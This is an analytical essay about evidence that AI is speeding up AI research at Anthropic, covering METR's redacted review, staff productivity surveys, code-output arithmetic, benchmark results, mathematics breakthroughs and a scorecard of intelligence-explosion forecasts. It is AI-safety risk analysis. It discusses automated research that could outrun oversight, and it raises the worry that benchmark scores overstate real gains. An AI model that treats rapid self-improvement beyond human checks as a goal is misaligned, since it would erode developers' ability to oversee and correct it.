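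The case that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Kaplan later disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which supports this. Interviews and staff surveys were also consistent with a doubling due to AI, though METR found them hard to interpret. Staff said that AI mostly sped up research by helping people, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

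METR also looked for obstacles to further progress and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop it in the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it had little confidence in its conclusion.

This finding is weaker evidence than it seems that an acceleration could continue despite scarce chips. Anthropic is still adding chips, so its lack of a bottleneck is little evidence that a company with a fixed stock would avoid one. The finding is better evidence for continued fast progress in 2027 than for a software intelligence explosion.

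METR also lists ways in which it could be wrong about the size of the acceleration:

- **Too low:** some growth rates had risen again recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.
- **Too high:** factors other than AI may have driven more of the progress, the early baseline may have been unusually low, and AECI consists of tasks whose answers somebody can easily check.

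The last of these matters most for the forecast. It takes months or years to judge whether a research direction was a good choice, so AECI would miss a weakness in choosing one. The agents that tried whole research projects failed mainly because of poor judgement.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence, including the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them relied on the removed material. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

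Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, though a company with something to hide could also make it. He said METR had also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

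The blogger thezvi reads the report as hinting that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence, and thinks Congress should subpoena the full version. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The full version might therefore add detail to the case without making it more certain.

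### Anthropic's own risk reports

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about how to judge this risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports that consider, among other things, whether its models could dangerously speed up AI research. Its February 2026 report based its conclusion on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

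The second report came out in August and covered February to July. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident of this than before, because its models had begun to score too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for further gains to show. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with noticeably less conviction.

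METR read the public and private versions of the report, along with other internal data. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The two positions are closer than they look. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's doubling compares Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace. By METR's 80% guess, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is also less than a doubling. Anthropic's sentence could therefore be accurate and still give readers too mild an impression.

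The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### What staff report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than either document. The table sets the main surveys side by side.

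| When | Who answered | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical staff, surveyed by METR | 3 times the speed, but 1.4–2 times the value of work |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic employees, about Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times the output |
| Some months before October 2026 | Anthropic employees using Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times the productivity |
| October 2026 | Anthropic employees using the best internal model | about 12 times the productivity |

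Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* gives the size and dates of the first survey, and The Decoder reports the second.

The last two rows come from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. METR considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

Such answers tend to be too high partly because AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey. AI might let somebody make a set of charts in five minutes instead of an hour, which is 12 times as fast, but if nobody would have bothered to make the charts by hand, they are worth much less than an hour of work. Respondents thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected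 2.5 times by March 2027. People also misjudge their own speed, as METR's first developer trial showed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the fourfold answer would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its present situation the same as having no AI but every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. It also gives a guess that a company needs about a fivefold speed-up in labour to double its rate of progress, because research takes compute as well as people.

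Earlier outside estimates were lower still. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. If METR is right, these outside estimates were too low, while company staff overestimated the speed-up.

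### From eight times the code to twice the speed

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the size of the overstatement in a note that he described as his own opinion and that some colleagues disagreed with (Kwa, 2026). He started from a simple model of a researcher's day.

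Suppose that a researcher spends half the day coding and the other half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. A standard way to combine the two is

research output = code^½ × other work^½

If AI multiplies the code by 8 but leaves the other work, such as coming up with ideas, unchanged, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Researchers who can easily replace one with the other would spend more time coding, and those who cannot would spend less. Under Kwa's more general version, each of the following combinations produces exactly eight times the code.

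| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

The gain hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time to that other work, so only an enormous hourly speed-up could have produced that much code. A modest speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers will have moved their time into coding.

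The eightfold figure also rules out the possibility that each piece of other work needs a fixed amount of code and any more is useless. In that case, researchers would produce at most twice as much code, because they could free up at most half of their day, which would at most double their other work.

A line of code may be worth less than it used to be, though. In METR's first developer trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of about 1.8. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.8 leaves a real increase of 4.4-fold, which lowers the gain in output to about 2.1-fold. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested a larger discount. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and half of the new code has almost no value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the gain in output is 1.6-fold.

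Kwa did not think wordiness could explain most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and 5.8 times the next quarter. His central estimate was a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher, not counting any AI help with work other than coding.

Greenblatt has suggested that research progress might grow roughly as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, AI that makes each researcher 2.8 times as productive without adding compute makes progress 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). With the discount for wordiness, progress is 1.5 times as fast, and with Rush's figures it is 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in labour, somewhat less than Redwood Research's guess of fivefold.

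The same formula converts the 12-fold gain in the October poll into progress about 3.9 times as fast. That exceeds even the threefold speedup that would not have surprised METR, so either the staff overestimated the gain or compute matters more than the formula assumes.

Anthropic's code output has since risen much further. In an October securities filing, the company said that its engineers had each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that Claude had written over 90% of code contributions in September. Taken at face value, 45 times the code would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and Rush's discount would reduce that to about 2.1. That happens to match METR's estimate, but the discount was a guess about much earlier code. The amount of code is becoming a worse measure as code gets easier to produce, since people ask for more code that they hardly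 need.

Claude's share of the code is even less informative. The Decoder reports that it was in the low single digits, in percent, before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The share cannot exceed 100%, and a company where AI writes every line may still have to wait for people to decide what to build.

### How much the models do alone

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Claude models. People supervised the work throughout, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

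thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, as extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The two published figures allow a wide range of dates. On a straight line through them, Claude leads half of the work by about February 2027 and all of it a year later. On an S-shaped curve, the more usual pattern when a new technology spreads, it leads half by October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027. Neither curve shows whether the remaining work is harder to hand over, and leading work under supervision does not mean Claude can do it unsupervised.

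Anthropic's tests of its models on coding problems show similar growth. On the hardest and least specified tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can score this test exactly, but the test covers only one part of AI development.

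OpenAI's internal data look much less impressive. Its models completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human help, and their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. The 86% is higher than 80% because it averages over shorter tasks, most of which were easier than 15-minute ones. It is odd that this horizon is so much shorter than those on METR's benchmark, where the best models reach many hours.

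Much of the gap comes from the success rate, because METR's headline figures are for 50% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, which makes OpenAI's figure of a quarter of an hour less surprising.

The tasks also differ. METR's are well defined, as Understanding AI points out, but an engineer's real request often depends on things nobody wrote down, such as how the team likes to organise its code or why an earlier attempt failed. A model that misses one of these fails even if its code runs.

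Benchmarks and work also differ in what counts as failure. Nobody can step in during a benchmark test, so a model that goes wrong has a chance to notice and recover. At work, somebody who sees a mistake will usually correct it, so the model can't finish unaided. Similarly, Anthropic, as quoted by Ftrain, says that only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasts longer than about 42 minutes, partly because Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt.

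AI time horizons can be far longer on some tasks than METR's estimates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A model can keep trying on such a task until it passes an automatic test. The same generation of models might therefore manage 15 minutes of ordinary office work and years of work on a well-specified program, so a forecast of automated AI research depends on which kind of work that research more closely resembles.

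Models that need this much help can still save people a lot of time. As a rough example, suppose a four-hour job consists of 16 pieces of 15 minutes, and a model has an 86% chance of completing each piece. It would complete all 16 unaided only 9% of the time, but a person supervising it would have to step in only about twice. The model could make that person several times faster, even though it would be almost useless on its own.

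This is also why a doubled pace does not imply that full automation is close. In the example, raising the success rate on each piece from 86% to 99% would cut interventions from about two per job to one every six jobs. The model would then finish the whole job alone 85% of the time. An improvement in reliability that looks small to a supervisor could be enough for the model to replace the person it had been assisting.

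### Other explanations for the acceleration

AI might not have caused most of the faster progress. In the spring of 2026, when the first signs appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discussed several possible causes: a fluke, a one-off increase in training compute, a general improvement in how well models act as agents, and AI's help to researchers. Only the last would be the start of a feedback loop.

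A one-time jump was plausible then. Claude Mythos Preview was a new and larger kind of model, and a single large step in the middle of a short series steepens the fitted trend line. If so, the pace should have dropped back once Anthropic returned to smaller steps. As thezvi points out, the public models alone are still consistent with one step at Mythos and a steady pace otherwise, but the unreleased models of the summer and autumn kept gaining at the faster rate. METR's finding about training compute also weakens the case for a one-time jump, since a bigger training run is its most obvious cause.

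The possibility that Anthropic tuned its models to the benchmarks is harder to dismiss. AECI includes hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and a company naturally works on the abilities it measures, often by training on exercises that resemble the tests. This can happen without dishonest intent. Epoch AI similarly warned that the 2024 acceleration might not extend to work that is hard to verify.

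METR accepted that AECI might overstate the gains for this reason, but cited evidence that the index had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact. Anthropic's pretraining loss, which a company cannot easily lower by training on benchmark-like exercises, has also fallen in 2026.

Revenue is another check on whether models are becoming more useful, because customers do not pay for benchmark scores. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. These figures fit accelerating usefulness and steady growth at each company equally well. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does.

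The third alternative is the shift of compute to reinforcement learning. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that models' time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024, and predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027. It would fall because a company that spends 5% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without buying more chips, but a company that spends 50% can only double it. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the company's total compute.

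This probably explains much of the acceleration in public models, which Epoch AI found coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024. It explains less well what happened at Anthropic after October 2025, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and so already includes most of the switch to reasoning models. The shift would have had to speed up a second time to double the pace again.

METR had Anthropic's figures for compute in each area of training and ruled out faster growth in training compute. The published version is less clear about whether compute shifted between areas while the total kept growing at the same rate, and Anthropic does not disclose the breakdown that could settle this. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, progress should slow as it runs out of compute to take from other stages of training. METR saw no sign that reinforcement learning would reach this limit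 within 12 months, though this was one of the judgements it trusted least.

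## Whether better AI research leads to systems beyond experts in every field

Even if AI takes over all the work of improving AI, the forecast also requires the automated researchers to build systems that outperform the best people in medicine, law, physics and every other field. Anthropic's records are a poor guide to whether this would happen, because AECI covers only easily checked tasks.

Forecasters also use different thresholds. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, uses AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. In cancer research, for example, DeepMind's threshold would require an AI to outperform a whole institute rather than match the best oncologist.

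### What "doctoral level" has meant

AI companies often describe their models by academic level. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel that models had advanced from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work, and that in coding they were already past that level.

Much of the evidence for such labels has come from exams. One of the best known is GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), which has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were studying for one, got 65% right. Clever people from other subjects got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on each question with full use of the web. Guessing would give 25%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, scored about 78%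 on the hardest questions, compared with 70% for experts. The company added that o1 was better only at some of the problems that a person with a PhD should be able to solve, and was not more capable in every respect.

An exam leaves out most of a researcher's job. Its questions are already chosen, have one right answer, and come with the necessary information. A researcher has to find a question worth months of work and decide whether a bad result means a bad idea or a badly run experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations coped with the engineering but failed at this kind of judgement.

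Patel once overestimated what an exam result would show about an AI's abilities. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson answered that it would be another benchmark like the others. AI reached the gold standard in 2025, and Patel now says that Sanderson was right.

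More recently, mathematicians have compared models with their own students. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London rates the best models in his area as at least equal to "a solid and indefatigable PhD student", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A PhD student is still learning to do research under supervision, so this is a lower bar than "doctoral level" suggests to most people.

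Even very capable AI help can leave much of a job untouched. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. A 50% gain means each piece of work takes two-thirds as long as before, so if AI made part of the job almost instant, that part took only about a third of the original time. The rest includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the argument until it is clear.

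### Mathematics

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In 2023, leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof passed verification in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

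A few famous cases could be unrepresentative, so Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. The ranking is useful because some of the problems AI solved in 2025 were so obscure that their solutions mattered little.

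OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve. A solution took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Even a 9% success rate is productive in mathematics, because failed attempts do little harm and a checker can pick out the proofs that work.

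The checker cannot detect whether a problem has been stated correctly. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* found that some were valid proofs of problems that had been mistranslated into Lean. Errors in stating the problem are much more likely in fields that have no formal language for it.

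People also disagree about which parts of mathematics AI can do. Patel accepts that AI's progress has leaned towards tasks like finding counterexamples, but in Binder's count of the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Patel also quotes a stronger objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields to study. Counting solved problems cannot test this, because people had already asked every question on the list.

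Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof fits Ord's description fairly well. In the letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude far outpaced him near the finish.

### Paid projects and physical experiments

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects where judges rate its work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

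This is some of the best evidence that AI can improve quickly at work that programs can't grade. But the best model still fell short on 59% of the projects. Clients had also already written a brief for each project, and matching a competent freelancer is much easier than surpassing the best person in a field.

Results are harder to find in fields that depend on physical experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, a commentary, calls the record in physics mixed. Many serious physicists now rely on AI, but an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure at one of the hardest problems in physics is weak evidence about AI's ability. The article's more useful point is that several theories can be consistent on paper, and only experiments can distinguish between them.

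That choice can take a very long time. In *Terence Tao*, the mathematician discussed planetary motion with Patel as an example. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre but gave the planets circular orbits, and his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older Earth-centred system. A program that chose theories by their accuracy would have rejected the better idea. Before Kepler got the orbits right, he worked on a beautiful but wrong theory that fitted the five regular solids into the gaps between the six known planets.

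AI could still surpass physicists if experiments are slow, because physicists have to wait for the same results. Slow experiments limit the pace of physics more than they limit AI's ability relative to physicists. But they also limit training. A model can attempt a million coding exercises in the time a laboratory takes to run one experiment, so it gets far less practice at judging which experiments are worth running than at coding.

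### Why checkable fields come first

According to Naam, AI has become superhuman at chess, Go and parts of mathematics and coding because these fields are ideal for reinforcement learning. In them, a machine can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours of playing against itself.

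Patel's comparison of AI research with mathematics depends on AI research having measurable results. Researchers can measure a model's pretraining loss and how much compute a new method saves. He thinks AI's weakness at asking deep questions matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a list of answers is of little use to them without new concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works. Persistently trying thousands of ideas could be enormously valuable to these companies.

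Patel's example is the Transformer. Its central component, attention, was already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. An AI that had read everything might have combined the known ideas sooner. Hindsight makes this easy to believe, but many able people worked on the problem during those two years without finding the Transformer.

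Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody first has to define a score that models cannot game, and that this is most of the work. In reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposed several tests of general ability, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

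These are good tests, but the scores that companies already use have failed to reflect important advances. Pretraining loss barely changed when OpenAI taught its models to reason. Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject algorithms that help only at scale, much as a test of accuracy would have led astronomers to reject Copernicus's model.

A company can test AI research directly by training a large model and seeing whether it is better. But that takes months and a large share of the company's chips, while Lean can check most proofs quickly and with little compute. AI research therefore falls between mathematics and physics in how easily results can be tested. AI should improve fastest at the parts that are easy to test, such as making training code run faster.

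In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models.

### One general skill or many separate ones

If AI becomes superhuman at AI research, Patel expects it to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He considers even GPT-6 narrow, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot do his video editor's job. Yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3.

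He thinks this happens because learning algorithms are general. Researchers invented the Transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at writing and generating images. They first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and those models are now useful for many other things. Better algorithms would therefore improve AI at all kinds of tasks, even if AI researchers had tested them on only a few.

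The economist Robin Hanson doubts that better AI research would lead to systems beyond experts in every field. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers two explanations for why some people are smarter than others. They might have a few general tricks for learning anything, in which case an AI that found those tricks could quickly master every job. Or everybody might have inherited the same large library of separate skills, which smarter people run on better hardware. Hanson thinks the second is more likely. If he is right, developers would have to put a great deal of work into each area separately, and an AI that improved explosively in mathematics and coding would still take decades to spread through the economy.

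People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well, so a student's high score in mathematics suggests broader ability. The same score may be weaker evidence of broad ability in an AI if its developers trained it heavily on mathematics. Naam likewise argues that superhuman ability in mathematics does not automatically bring superhuman judgement in other areas. He notes that the strongest models still need far more training data than people, struggle to learn from experience, and fail at some tasks that people find easy.

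Hanson also points out that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, though economists would expect it to if AI made programmers much more productive. A reader replied that coding agents had been good for only about a year, too short for most employers to have changed their hiring plans.

The reader's explanation is plausible because new technology often takes a long time to change how people work. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, uses the example of electricity in factories. Owners gained little when they first swapped steam engines for electric generators, and they spent 40 years learning to rearrange the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. But an AI could be better than every expert for years before most employers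 reorganised around it, so slow adoption is weak evidence about the AI's ability.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the disagreement because its projects are very different from mathematics. The rise to 41.3% is what Patel would expect if better models are better at nearly everything, but it would support Hanson if companies had trained their models separately on each kind of project. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did.

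Amodei's position is between the two. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi (2026) reports that Amodei sees plenty of evidence that models generalise beyond what they practised, and thinks that even if they do not, AI will be able to do every task whose results can be checked. thezvi adds that this category is larger than it looks, because many uncheckable jobs consist mostly of checkable pieces. This is true of much of software engineering, where a program can check whether each part of a product works, though not whether the company should be making it.

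AI might also pass human experts without an explosion. On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith predicts that progress at the current rate will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Genewein and colleagues list self-improving AI as only one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI agents working together, and companies could follow all four at once.

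### The data objection

In fields where answers can't be checked automatically, AI learns mostly from people, who write examples, grade answers and share what they know. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise severely limits how fast his company can work. For example, training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text requires skilled attackers to design the tasks, and the supply of them is limited. If a company tries to go too fast, he said, "you'll just produce slop".

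Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks the problem affects AI research itself. Good research depends on things people learn on the job and never write down, such as a sense of which ideas are promising. Some of the necessary data does not exist because nobody has run the studies. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

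AI-written data may not fill the gap. A model can write mathematics problems because it can check the answers, but it may lack the knowledge of hospitals or courtrooms needed to write realistic practice tasks for them.

Patel used to agree with much of this. Transformer quotes him as expecting AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. He now expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments as exist today. Noahpinion quotes his estimate that each automated engineer would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a researcher who works ten times as fast for all 168 hours of the week, instead of 40, does 42 times as much. But speed alone does not solve McIntyre's problem that somebody has to know what a good task looks like.

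Patel's other reply is that past improvements in training data came mainly from better filtering and AI-written text. The people who made these improvements needed expertise only in machine learning. The experiments he published in September support this for web text, but they are much weaker evidence about how to teach a model medicine.

The most ambitious reply is that better learning algorithms would need far less data. Human learning shows that this is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more driving data. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks automated researchers would probably close much of this gap quickly. He also expects that an AI able to quickly learn fields as different as law, video games and drug discovery would have found a learning method that works almost anywhere. It might then need only a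 small sample of human-made tasks to confirm that the method works in a new field.

The driving comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a 17-year-old has already spent roughly 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and learning how other people behave. But almost none of those hours were driving lessons, which supports Davidson's view that learning one area can make learning another much easier. An AI that learned as efficiently might need fewer drug trials, but it would still have to wait for each one to finish.

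Reed answers that inventing a new way of learning is "precisely the kind of thing" an automated researcher would be worse at. The reply to the data objection therefore depends on AI being good at the part of AI research that is hardest to check. Genewein and colleagues suggest a less demanding route that may work, in which models generate their own data by acting in simulations and in the real world. Hanson notes, however, that physics simulations have so far brought limited gains.

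Patel's video-game test would be fairly direct evidence on this question, because a model has no expert examples to learn from in a game it has never seen. He says people master new games quickly and current models do not.

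## Forecasts compared with results since 2024

Nobody can yet test whether automated researchers would build a superintelligence, but some people who expect it have dated the steps leading to it. Aschenbrenner did so in June 2024, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for almost every step. Enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts against events.

Four reviews have already compared the forecasts with results. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared Aschenbrenner's essay with events up to May 2026. Harris (2026), in *How did Leo do*, had Claude check the essay's main claims in March, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) followed in June. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). All four reviews came out before autumn 2026, and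 newer results change some of their verdicts.

### Which predictions came true

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Models match experts on GPQA, the doctoral-level science test | Next model generation or two | Correct, in September 2024 |
| Aschenbrenner | A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Behind in March 2026, at $60 billion |
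| Aschenbrenner | Open models fade | No date | Wrong so far |
| Aschenbrenner | AI makes research work 1.5 to 2 times as fast | 2026/27 | About right at Anthropic |
| Aschenbrenner | The US government runs an AGI project | 2027/28 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner | AI does the whole job of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | A model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Mid-2025 | Missed, at 74.5% |
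| Kokotajlo and colleagues | The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Four months late |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | The leading company has annual revenue of $18 billion | Late 2025 | Correct, at about $20 billion |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | A company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Late 2025 | Probably wrong |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Roughly right at Anthropic |
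| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence | December 2027 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts were about what models would be able to do and what companies would need to build them. The best GPQA score was about 60% when he wrote, and by May 2026 a Google model had reached 94.3%. He also predicted that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would, and by May 2026 the wait for large gas turbines had reached six years.

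Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with predicting reasoning models before any existed. Some of that credit is doubtful, because Aschenbrenner had recently worked at OpenAI, which was presumably already developing o1.

Harris calls revenue his clearest miss. One reader objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with three months still to go, isn't that bad. If revenue had kept doubling every six months from $60 billion, as the essay assumed, it would have reached $100 billion in about August, a month or two later than forecast.

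The only forecast the June scorecard rates "clearly wrong" is the essay's expectation that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would fade. That verdict still holds. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. Some of the catching up comes from distillation, so the scorecard's author has wondered whether "wrong" is too harsh. If research at one company were already speeding itself up, as in an intelligence explosion, its followers should be falling further behind, unless copying speeds up as well.

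Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been less accurate. Dubach found no merger of AI companies, no coalition of democracies and no trillions of dollars from Congress, and the US government loosened the chip export controls that Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averaged very different measures, including benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and compute. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. If both grades measured the same thing, the world would have covered about 6 months of the scenario in the nine months to December 2025 and about 18 months of it in the next ten. They more likely measure different things, because the second covers only the speed-up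 from AI at one company.

The five-month lead also depends on how overall progress is converted to software progress. METR's figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, as Forethought assumes, software progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). In the scenario, software progress is 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026 and 3 times as fast in January 2027, so by this rougher method Anthropic was only a month or two ahead.

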